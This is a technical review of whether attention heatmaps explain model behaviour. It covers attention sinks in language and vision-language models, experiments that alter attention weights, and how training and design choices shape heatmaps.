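Attention weights alone cannot show whether an attention sink is a null position or a staging area for information that the model collects later. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that these rival accounts predict the same measurable signature.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, examined the value vectors and what the heads add to each position. They distinguished no-op sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero, from broadcast sinks, which have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every position. When they trained small models on tasks that called for one behavior or the other, each task produced the expected kind of sink. They then found both kinds in DINOv2-G, a large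 image transformer. Most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while a second group in deeper layers had vectors of ordinary length.

Editing the sinks' value vectors confirmed that the difference between no-op and broadcast sinks matters. Zeroing a no-op sink's value vector barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector changed the representation much more. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value vector had a large effect. Replacing it with the sink's vector from another image had a much smaller effect, so most of what these sinks broadcast seems to be the same for every image.

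If language models also contain both kinds, Llama's rise in perplexity could come partly from broadcast sinks rather than from subtraction. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes sinks with large value vectors, which strongly affect a language model's output, from other sinks, which do not.

Removing the attention to a no-op sink was also disruptive, although removing its value vector was not. The worked example suggests why. With the sink's value vector set to zero, the content token still has a weight of 0.2 and the output has a length of 0.2. If the sink is removed from the softmax, the content token's weight rises to 1 and the output becomes five times as long. A sink that adds nothing to the output can still affect it greatly by keeping weight away from other tokens. Contribution weights don't measure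 this effect because they are calculated with the attention weights held fixed.

An experiment on Gemma 7B fits this explanation. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced how far the change spread to other positions. Without the start-of-text token, the change spread much further and the heads' attention became more diffuse. The paper concludes that sinks protect deep models from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar.

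Sinks in the middle of a text may serve a different purpose. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) found a head in Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with two sinks, each of which added a shared component to the tokens that attended to it. The tokens were still grouped by sink many layers later. The researchers propose that later layers use this component as a tag, and they accept that first-token sinks may simply switch heads off.

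Their evidence that the model uses the tags is indirect. A compressed version of Phi-3 that kept its sinks gained more from worked examples in the prompt than two versions that had lost some of theirs, but the compression methods also differed in other ways.

### What a column stands for in later layers

Even an accurate contribution weight applies to a position in one layer, not to a word in the text. By the middle of a model, the vector at each position contains information that earlier heads have copied from other positions. If an early head copies information about "dog" to the position of "barked", a later head can retrieve that information by attending to "barked". In Claude Haiku 3.5, the article "a" carried information about Zambia in the same way.

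*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) measured how quickly this mixing separates attention from the original words. For each head, the paper calculated how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each vector entering the layer, and then in each original input token. It used 1,800 texts of up to 64 tokens.

The responses to the vectors entering the layer closely matched the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. Responses to the original tokens matched the weights much less closely. After four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. A heatmap from a late layer of BERT is therefore a poor guide to which words a head draws on.

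The close match within a layer is consistent with the finding that value vectors differ in length, because Pascual and colleagues measured sensitivity to changes, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each token adds. If the attention weights stay fixed, a small change to a token's vector passes through the value matrix and reaches the output multiplied by the token's weight, however long its value vector is. The output can therefore be sensitive to changes in a token with a large weight even if the token adds little because its value vector is short.

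Mixing can also make heatmaps misleading about whether information comes from earlier or later words. BERT's early layers attend mostly to earlier positions and its later layers mostly to later ones. But when Pascual and colleagues traced the information back to the input, they found that the later layers drew on earlier and later words fairly evenly, because the vectors at later positions already contained information about earlier words.

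In heads with a bright stripe on the separators, the information traced back to words across the text, which suggests that the separators had collected general context in earlier layers. The separators' short value vectors mean that a head adds little of this context, but what it adds can come from the whole text, even though the heatmap shows attention to a single punctuation-like token.

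## Experiments that alter attention and check the output

Contribution weights are calculated with the attention weights held fixed, so they cannot show what a model would do if its attention weights were different. Researchers test this by changing the attention weights in a trained model and comparing the new output with the original. If a very different heatmap leads to the same answer, the original heatmap is weak evidence of why the model gave that answer.

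### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran this test on recurrent networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence followed from another. The networks read each text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a classifier turned the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task, the last step was

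ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ))

Here hₜ is the vector at word t, αₜ is its attention weight, θ is a vector the classifier has learned, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights among the words, 100 times per text, and left everything else unchanged. For many texts the typical change in the prediction was small, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. They then searched, text by text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but kept the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification), and often found weights close to the maximum possible distance. In one negative movie review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste", a plausible reason for the model's score of 0.01, but the score stayed the same when the weight was on "was" instead.

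This can happen because the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the words' scores, θ · hₜ, as the second form of the equation shows. Because the network is recurrent, the vector at "was" contains information about the words around it, so its score can be close to that of "waste". If both scores are −4.6, moving all the weight from one word to the other leaves the prediction at 0.01.

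The one clear exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the weights greatly changed the model's predictions for the patients it had judged diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that only a few words in these summaries are strong evidence of the disease. They also tried simpler networks that processed each word separately, and found that attention weights in these networks agreed much better with a standard measure of each word's influence. On movie reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 in the recurrent networks.

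Six months later, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that an alternative map does not make the learned one meaningless, because a prediction can have several adequate explanations and a heatmap may offer one of them. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and had found new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced those maps. The average movie review in the data has 179 words, and 179 scores can be weighted in a great many ways that give the same average.

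Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four stricter tests:

- **Even weights.** They retrained the networks with the same weight on every word. On two news tasks, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01. These networks hardly needed attention, so they could not settle the dispute. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight networks from different random starting values to measure how much heatmaps vary anyway. The maps were stable for short movie-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative maps for those patients less surprising.
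- **A trained adversary.** They trained complete networks to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible.
- **A simpler classifier.** They trained a classifier that processes each word without its neighbours, and forced it to use attention weights from the earlier networks.

The third test partly supported Jain and Wallace. On movie reviews, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original network, although their attention differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. A properly trained network can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different heatmaps. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the adversary also had to copy the original network's mistakes. Without that requirement, even more alternative heatmaps might exist.

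The original maps did better in the fourth test. On movie reviews, the simpler classifier scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with even weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. On one of the four tasks, classifying types of anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention usually learns something real about which words matter. But the adversary may have moved the evidence from "waste" to the vector at "was", where the simpler classifier could not use it even if the adversary relied on it. The test is therefore good evidence that the original weights pick out informative words, but much weaker evidence that the original network depended on those weights.

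### The task makes a large difference

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) repeated the alterations on a wider range of tasks. The table shows how many points recurrent networks lost when the researchers shuffled the attention weights after training, made them equal after training, or kept them equal from the start of training.

| Task | Original score | Shuffled after training | Even after training | Even from the start |
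|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying movie reviews | 90.7 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 75.7 | −41.0 | −42.9 | −41.8 |
| Answering questions about news articles | 63.4 | −54.8 | −55.9 | −30.8 |
| Translating image captions | 31.3 | −29.7 | −29.4 | −10.4 |

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by what the attention layer compares. In a network that classifies a single text, the layer compares every word with the same learned vector, so it works like a fixed filter. In the other tasks, the comparison also depends on a question, a second sentence or the translation so far, so the network needs attention to find the relevant part of the text. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary to produce different maps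 on question answering and inference. The finding that maps are easy to replace is therefore strongest for classifying single texts.

The last two columns of the table measure different things. A translation network loses 29.4 points if its attention weights are made equal after training, but only 10.4 if they are equal throughout training, because it can then learn to compensate. Altering a trained model shows how much that model depends on its attention pattern, but may exaggerate how much the task requires one.

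### Tests on transformers

The networks in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer, just before the classifier. In a transformer, changing the weights in an early layer also changes the queries and keys of later layers, and other heads may supply the missing information. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions mainly to recurrent networks, so transformers required new experiments. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) attributes the later shift from viewing attention maps to intervening on heads partly to this dispute.

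In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's heatmap with its average over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the words. They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six language tasks. With every head replaced, performance fell by 8% on average and never by more than 20%. Replacing half the heads lowered performance only a little, and sometimes improved it slightly. Models that originally performed better had larger drops in performance.

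About 90% of the average maps still had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on BERT-style marker tokens. This structure mattered when RoBERTa had to identify names of people and places. Its F1 score was 0.92 originally, 0.89 with average maps and 0.57 with the heads switched off. Many heads therefore seem to need a particular pattern, but much the same pattern works for every text. The result may understate how much the models depended on attention, because Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which could have made up for some of the damage. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch with frozen random query and key matrices also come close to standard ones, but that models whose random weights ignore the text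 do notably worse.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's heatmap from the text alone. They then replaced heads' own maps with the programs' maps in three text-generating models (GPT-2, TinyLlama and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model), starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. When the researchers instead gave each head a program from a different category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

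Very different maps therefore matter in these transformers, at least when several heads change at once. The wrong maps did even more harm than switching the heads off, and sinks are a likely reason. Hayes and colleagues think that most of the heads they replaced first were sink heads, which add little to the output. Moving such a head's weight to ordinary tokens would make it add a lot of unwanted information. In TinyLlama, replacing a head's map with a good program was no better than switching the head off until about a quarter of the heads had changed, so a close match to a sink head's map is weak evidence of whether the model needs that head.

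Smaller changes to attention can have almost no effect on predictions. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised attention to those tokens by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances offset losses at longer ones. A larger Llama model did worse, but in only two runs.

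By contrast, inserting new commas at clause boundaries reduced the loss of accuracy in GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B more than inserting random words did. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words help through the information models compute at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive. The evidence is only suggestive, because they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, where the average weight was still below 0.02. Their comparison of fact retrieval across models adds little support. OPT-1.3B retrieved more facts than the smaller Llama model, but its attention also fell off more slowly with distance, so attention could explain the difference.

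### Image sinks and their keys

Vision-language models offer a clearer test, because researchers can mark the object a question is about and check whether attention falls on it. These models convert an image into tokens and pass them to a language model along with the question. *SAGE* (2026) shows heatmaps in which attention in the early and final layers falls on almost the same parts of the image whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. Even so, people often read these heatmaps as a record of where the model looked.

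In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026), Zhang, Martin and colleagues studied attention sinks in ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. They mainly used V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images. Each image comes with a box around the object in question, and the box typically covers 0.3 to 0.4% of the image tokens. They defined an image sink as an image token outside the box that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention to the image were spread evenly. In seven of the models, these sinks received between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention to the image in the layer where they were strongest. Most of the sinks stayed the same when the researchers replaced the question with a generic prompt.

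All ten models also have a text sink, often the first token. Zhang and colleagues suspected that image sinks attract attention in the same way. If most queries match the text sink's key, they will also match any image key that points in the same direction. To measure this, the researchers used a centered cosine similarity:

cⱼ = ⟨kⱼ − k̄, k_sink − k̄⟩ / (‖kⱼ − k̄‖ ‖k_sink − k̄‖)

Here kⱼ is the key of image token j, k_sink is the key of the text sink, and k̄ is the average image key. Subtracting the average removes what all the image keys have in common. In each of the seven models, a randomly chosen image sink had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen non-sink image token at least 99% of the time. Earlier studies had used the size of a token's internal vector to find sinks, but this method failed in the Gemma-4 models.

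Two experiments on 20 images showed that the direction of a token's key causes it to attract attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the keys of the image sinks reduced their share of the image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. The researchers then gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and these tokens received 97% of the image attention, compared with 4% when they were given a random key of the same length.

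The direction seems to come from the language model, not the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and image sinks receive 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second.

### Removing the sinks from the map

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues edited the keys in every layer. They selected image tokens with a similarity above 0.5 and changed each key as follows:

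kⱼ ← kⱼ − (⟨kⱼ, u⟩ − m)u

The vector u has length 1 and points in the direction of the text sink's key, and m is the median of ⟨k, u⟩ over all image keys. If a selected key has a component of 5 along u and m is −1, the edit subtracts 6u. The key's component becomes −1, like that of a typical image token, and the rest of the key stays the same. Setting the component to zero would not always work, because in Pixtral-12B ordinary image keys point away from the text sink, so a key with a component of zero would still stand out. The edit does not change queries or value vectors, and it skips any layer in which more than 2% of the image tokens qualify.

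The table compares the seven models that have strong image sinks. The second and third columns describe the sinks before the edit, in the layer where they are strongest. The third column gives the length of the sinks' combined contribution divided by the length of the whole attention output.

| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Relative length of sinks' contribution | Most-attended image token inside target box, before and after | Answers unchanged |
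|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 0% → 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0.13 | 0% → 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 0% → 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 0% → 16% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 1.20 | 1% → 0% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 1.00 | 0% → 0% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 0% → 0% | 78% |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token fell inside the target box in 0% of cases before the edit and 47% after it. Yet 99% of the answers stayed the same, and accuracy was 73% both times.

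The 0% and 47% figures are averages over several layers. In the best single layer of the unedited model, the most-attended image token was already inside the box for 80% of the images. That layer's attention map therefore located the object, but a plot of a later layer, or of an average of later layers, would not have shown this.

The target came first after the edit because the sinks no longer outranked it, not because it received more attention. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.10 and a target token has a weight of 0.01. On a heatmap scaled to its largest weight, the target starts at a tenth of the colour scale. Once the sink is gone, the target may be the strongest cell, although its weight is still 0.01.

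Most of the image sinks' attention went back to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose from 57% to 67% in Qwen3-VL-8B. The edit thus moved weight between tokens that add little, which helps explain why it was harmless. In the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral models, the image sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as those of typical image tokens, and they point in much the same direction as the text sink's.

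Zhang and colleagues also tested keeping the freed attention on the image by spreading it over the other image tokens in proportion to the attention each already had. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the target rose up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy did not improve. InternVL3.5-8B gave the same result after a two- to threefold increase. This method also disturbed the models' output more than the key edit did. Even a large increase in attention to the right object is therefore not enough to improve the answer.

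Deleting bright tokens from the plotted map is simpler than changing the model but works less well. Zhang and colleagues deleted every image token that received more than 100 times an even share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended remaining token was inside the box in only 20% of cases. In InternVL3.5-2B, which has no strong image sinks, 86% of the tokens above the threshold were inside the box, so the method mostly deleted tokens from the target.

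The key edit can also reduce accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 68% to 61% because the edit changed ordinary tokens in an early layer and created a new sink there. Editing only the upper three quarters of the layers almost eliminated the loss. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) reports that ordinary image and question tokens also have positive or negative components along the direction of the sink's key, and that shrinking these components changes how the tokens compete with one another for attention.

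### Gemma-4: a similar map with a different function

Image sinks look similar on a heatmap in Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL, receiving 65% of the image attention in Gemma-4-E4B and 70% in Qwen3-VL-8B. But the value vectors of Gemma-4's sinks are of ordinary size, so the sinks' contribution is about as long as the layer's whole output. In Gemma-4-12B and E2B it is even longer than the output, because the contributions of other tokens partly cancel it. Removing the sinks' contribution would rotate the output by roughly 6 degrees in Qwen3-VL-8B and by about 48 to 89 degrees in the Gemma-4 models.

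This seems to happen because, in most Gemma-4 layers, a query can attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens. A large image fills this window, so the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink before the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reducing the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fit in the window. Attention to the strongest image token fell by a factor of three to five, and 37 to 49% of the question's attention went to the text before the image. The smaller image was also less detailed, which may account for some of the change.

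The edit to the keys is a weaker test of what these sinks do, because it hardly removed them. In Gemma-4-12B, the strongest image token's share of attention fell only from 15% to 13%. The edit still changed 15% of that model's answers on V* and clearly shifted the probabilities it gave to possible answers. But on another set of high-resolution images, the probabilities barely moved in any of the three Gemma-4 models, and the researchers have not found out why. The value-vector measurements are therefore stronger evidence that Gemma-4's sinks affect its output. How much the sinks affect the final answer appears to depend on the images.

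### Using a map to find something

An attention map that does not explain a model's answer can still help locate an object. Zhang and colleagues built a system that gives a model a second, closer view of part of an image. When the model becomes uncertain about its next token while reasoning about a question, the system crops the region with the most attention, a third of the image's width and height, and adds the crop to the model's reasoning. The system edits the keys only to choose the crop, so the model that answers is unchanged.

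Accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points across ten models and four sets of questions, and it rose in 39 of the 40 combinations. That average includes Gemma-4, for which the researchers used unedited maps from layers with few image sinks. In the 28 combinations where they tried both raw and cleaned maps, crops from raw maps added 2.9 points and crops from cleaned maps added 4.1, so most of the gain came from the second look and 1.2 points came from cleaning the map.

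Cleaning the map improved crop placement much more than accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, crops from the cleaned map contained the target 90% of the time, compared with 22% for the raw map. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with the cleaned map and 2.1 with the raw one, a difference of only three questions on a test where the model had already received the image at full resolution.

The crops helped Qwen3-VL more when the system had shrunk the original image to fit the model's limits. All three sizes of the model improved significantly on the largest images, which had been shrunk to about a third of their original pixels. The shrinking may also explain why crops improved accuracy when extra attention to the target did not, since a larger attention weight cannot restore details that the model never received, while a crop can.

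## From a pair of heatmaps to a claim about a design

Researchers who propose a new form of attention compare two models that they or others trained separately, and often draw a conclusion about every model of either design. A pair of heatmaps, one from the old design and one from the new, supports that conclusion only if five premises hold. The table lists each premise with a test and a result that would count against the premise.

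| Premise | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmaps shown are typical. | Score every head on randomly chosen texts. | Most heads differ little, or in the opposite direction. |
| The visible difference survives measurement. | Choose the score, the text length and the treatment of sinks in advance. | The difference disappears in the scores. |
| The new design caused the difference. | Train both designs on the same data with the same settings and several random seeds. | Seeds or training settings change the maps as much as the design does. |
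| The difference changes what the heads output. | Compare contribution weights or output vectors. | The outputs are nearly the same. |
| That change produces the benefit. | Remove the component responsible, or train the new design with the pattern suppressed. | The benefit remains. |

If each of the five premises had a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true would be only 33%. A new design can still be better if some of them are false, because its test scores do not depend on its heatmaps. But the explanation for the scores would then be wrong and would give no reason to expect the same gain on another task or in a larger model.

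### One design praised for both focus and spread

*Change of Thought* (Mathur, Doan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called the SELF-Transformer. An ordinary head calculates its attention weights once. A SELF-Transformer head uses its output to recalculate the weights, and repeats this until the output stops changing or it reaches 100 rounds. The paper prints two heatmaps for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", one from each design. Each shows a single head, and the paper doesn't state how the heads were chosen. A head in one model has no natural counterpart in another, so the two heatmaps could differ simply because the heads do different jobs.

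Mathur and colleagues describe their own heatmap as more focused, with strong cells linking "fox" and "jumps", and the standard one as more distributed. They soon describe a second figure from their design as "a more distributed pattern of attention" and call this generally more useful. That figure's caption describes a progressive focus on "jumps" and "brown".

The descriptions may be less contradictory than they sound, because they mix up how concentrated a row is with where its weight falls. The distinction matters because a heatmap cannot be evidence against a design if both focus and spread are treated as evidence for it. Mathur and colleagues mainly object that the standard model's tokens attend to themselves. A row that puts all its weight on its own token is as concentrated as a row can be, so "distributed" is the wrong word for it. Their objection is easy to test by measuring the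 weight on the main diagonal in every head. They report that 63% of the standard model's heads in the first six layers give more than half of their attention to the token itself, but they give no matching figure for their own model.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how little a heatmap may reveal about performance. Two models, each with one attention layer of two heads, learned to complete sequences in which the tokens A and B appear as a pair, and A later appears again, followed by a blank to be filled with B. The SELF-Transformer was right 91.1% of the time and the standard model 63.1%. Yet the heatmaps, taken from the head with the clearest pattern in each model, look similar. In both, most of the attention weight from the blank goes to the first A, although the pattern is often sharper in the SELF-Transformer.

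That bright cell cannot supply the answer by itself, because with only one attention layer, the vector at the first A contains no information about the token after it. That position can identify the token as A, but the information about B has to come from a fainter cell or from the other head. Even a typical, accurately measured difference in the weight on A would therefore leave most of the 28-point gap unexplained.

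The main language results do not isolate the effect of the design either. The scores listed for rival models are representative published results, so differences in training could explain part of the SELF-Transformer's advantage. The size of that advantage is also unclear, because the model's average on GLUE, a set of language tests, is 88.4% in the results table but 85.7% in the conclusion.

### When focus or spread is the right goal

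Research groups also disagree about which pattern is desirable. Some models diagnose cancer from microscope slides by dividing each slide into tiles and using attention weights to combine the tiles into one diagnosis. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) criticize softmax in these models for concentrating on a few tiles and missing much of the tumour.

By contrast, *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a merit that more than 99% of its attention weights are exactly zero. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (Su, 2026) also aims for more selective attention, and replaces the softmax in an image transformer with a function called entmax-1.5.

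Instead of softmax, Ye and colleagues use a normalized sigmoid, which converts each logit s to σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a value between 0 and 1, and then divides by the total for the row. Su uses entmax-1.5, which gives a token the weight [(s − τ)/2]² if its logit is above a threshold τ, and zero otherwise, with τ set so that the row's weights sum to one. The table applies softmax and these two functions to the same logits.

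| Logit | Softmax | Normalized sigmoid | Entmax-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| −3 | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0 |

The heatmaps would look different even though the logits are identical. Some of the difference between an old and a new design can therefore come from the formula, before either model has learned anything. The zeros in Threshold Differential Attention come largely from the formula, because the design sets a threshold for each row based on the text's length and discards whatever falls below it. Huang and colleagues prove that the expected number of irrelevant tokens above the threshold stays bounded as the text grows. They describe the model's performance as "competitive", which does not suggest that the zeros make it better.

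The table also shows that the normalized sigmoid is selective. It gives the two high-scoring tokens nearly equal weights and the low-scoring token very little. Ye and colleagues prove that no single rescaling of the logits can make softmax do both in every case. Their goal is to cover all the relevant tiles, which is compatible with Su's goal of ignoring irrelevant patches.

Opposite preferences for diffuse or concentrated attention are justified when tasks differ in how many tokens matter. If a question depends on one token in a text of 10,000, the ideal attention row has an entropy of zero. Now suppose a slide has 10,000 tiles and tumour covers 5% of them. A row that spreads its weight evenly over those 500 tiles has an entropy of 0.67 after division by ln n. But a row spread evenly over 500 healthy tiles has the same entropy, so entropy cannot show whether a head found the tumour. Checking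 that requires an independent record of which tokens matter, such as the tumour outlines that come with Ye and colleagues' test slides.

Selectivity matters in Su's task for a different reason. To label every part of an image, a model needs a vector describing the content of each patch, and Su argues that softmax lets information about the whole image leak into patches where it does not belong. But Su also found that accurate localization is not enough. The patch most similar to the image's summary token was on the main object more often in early layers than in deeper ones, yet the early layers' features were much worse for labelling the image.

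### Separating the pattern from the rest of the design

New designs often change several things at once, and the change visible in a heatmap may not be the one that helps. Ye and colleagues combine three changes. During training, an "anchor" copy of the attention module follows a slow-moving average of the model's parameters, and the model learns to match the anchor's attention. The anchor uses the normalized sigmoid instead of softmax, which encourages broader maps. The model also randomly drops some of its learned summary tokens to reduce overfitting.

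Ye and colleagues added the anchor to four existing methods, first with softmax and then with the normalized sigmoid, and tested them on three sets of slides. The anchor alone raised the F1 score by an average of 0.028 across the 12 combinations, and replacing softmax with the normalized sigmoid added another 0.006. The anchor made the larger contribution in nine of the 12. The normalized sigmoid mattered somewhat more in the full system, where the F1 score on a set of breast-tissue slides was 0.781 with it and 0.759 without it, but the reported variation around each score was about 0.03 to 0.04.

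The complete system's heatmaps highlight more of the tumour than those of its rivals. But most of the improvement in diagnosis seems to come from making attention steadier during training, which a heatmap of the finished model cannot show. When Ye and colleagues put the normalized sigmoid directly in the model instead of in the anchor, performance fell, which they attribute to training signals that almost vanished. So a function that favours broad attention can help or hurt, depending on where in the system it is used.

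Su's comparison is cleaner because only the attention function changed. Both image transformers trained for 200 passes through the same data under the same protocol. With entmax, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 42.8% to 48.8% on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs. The gains were smaller on two other image-labelling datasets (2.1 and 1.1 points), and errors in estimating depth hardly changed.

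This is fairly good evidence that the function helped, although Su did not repeat the training with other random seeds. The evidence that it helped by making attention more selective is weaker, because the paper's images show the main directions of variation in the patch vectors, not attention weights. Entmax can make attention selective, but the results don't show which heads became more selective or whether those heads produced the gain.

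### The same design can produce different heatmaps

Training can change a model's heatmaps even if its design stays the same. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* tests this with an image transformer of eight layers and eight heads per layer. The researchers kept the architecture and optimizer fixed and switched three common training techniques on and off in all eight combinations. AutoAugment distorts the shapes and colours of training images. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels to match. Label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain.

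The table shows four of the eight combinations on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The entropy is for the most concentrated head, as a fraction of its maximum possible value. The last column converts this to the equivalent number of equally weighted patches, out of 64.

| Training techniques | Accuracy | Lowest head entropy | Equivalent patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 48.5% | 0.551 | 9.9 |
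| AutoAugment only | 55.2% | 0.763 | 23.9 |
| CutMix only | 55.1% | 0.096 | 1.5 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.047 | 1.2 |

The models in the first and last rows have the same architecture, though someone who saw the most concentrated head from each could easily attribute the difference to a new kind of attention. The lowest entropy was at most 0.106 in all four combinations with CutMix and at least 0.551 in all four without it. The researchers suggest that CutMix forces the model to recognize objects from fragments, which encourages early heads to attend to nearby patches.

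In the middle rows, AutoAugment and CutMix each raised accuracy by almost seven points, but only CutMix produced a nearly winner-take-all head. With AutoAugment, even the most concentrated head was more diffuse than before. So an attention pattern that appears alongside better scores did not necessarily cause them.

Each combination had only one training run, and the full protocol had a much smaller effect on how far heads attended in the other two image sets. Training also stopped when accuracy on held-out images stopped improving, so the models may have trained for different lengths of time, which could account for some of the difference in their maps.

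Changing the training objective can have a similar effect. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) builds on DINOv2, a method for training image models without labels. It adds an objective in which one copy of the model receives a cropped region of an image and a second copy receives the whole image. The second copy keeps only the five of its 16 last-layer heads that attend most to that region, and learns to match the first copy's output. Another objective hides the region from the first copy and keeps the heads in the second that attend most to the rest of the image.

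The mean entropy of individual heads fell from 0.884 to 0.749 of the maximum. With 196 patches, that is equivalent to a drop from about 106 equally weighted patches to about 52. The heads also specialized in different parts of the image, so averaging their maps before calculating the entropy hid almost all of the change. The entropy of the averaged maps fell from 0.927 to 0.917, equivalent to a drop from about 133 patches to 126.

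The new objectives made the attention maps better outlines of objects without clearly making the model's features more useful. Nozawa and colleagues tested the maps by averaging them across heads, marking every patch above the mean as part of an object, and comparing the result with the true outline. The overlap rose from 63.7% to 67.3%. They tested the features by training a simple classifier on them to label regions, and the large models showed no clear advantage either way. Accuracy in classifying whole images fell by about one point.

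What counts as matched training is not always clear. Both of these models trained for 500,000 steps, but the one with the additional objectives took five days and ten hours, almost twice as long as the original's two days and 22 hours. Matching the number of steps is a fair way to isolate the effect of the additional objectives, but someone with a fixed computing budget would also want to know how the original model performs after five days of training.

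Random seeds matter too, since earlier experiments on recurrent networks found that some attention maps vary widely from one seed to another. If a new design and an old one did not differ in concentration, the new one would still look more concentrated half the time with one training run of each. With three runs of each, all three new models would be more concentrated than all three old ones only one time in 20. Comparing several seeds can therefore provide evidence that a single pair of models cannot, however many heatmaps are drawn from it.

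### Do reported gains survive a retest?

Even the benefit that a heatmap is supposed to explain may not appear in another laboratory's set-up. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many proposed modifications to the transformer in one shared setting and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did help either were small changes or came from the codebase used for the retest.

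Retesting designs under shared training settings can be unfair to one that needs different settings, so a failed retest does not prove the original result wrong. But it suggests that the gain depends on details the heatmaps do not show. The study predates both the Differential Transformer and gated attention, so it is a reason to be initially doubtful of new designs in general, but it is not evidence about those two.

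Recent image research has similar examples. Su retested register tokens, which are extra input tokens that represent no part of the image and give a model somewhere to store general information. The tokens raised the score for labelling image regions by 1.5 points on PASCAL VOC but slightly lowered it on the two other datasets. Ye and colleagues compared 12 methods on a set of lymph-node slides, using two image encoders. HDMIL ranked first with one encoder and second to last with the other on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates classes.

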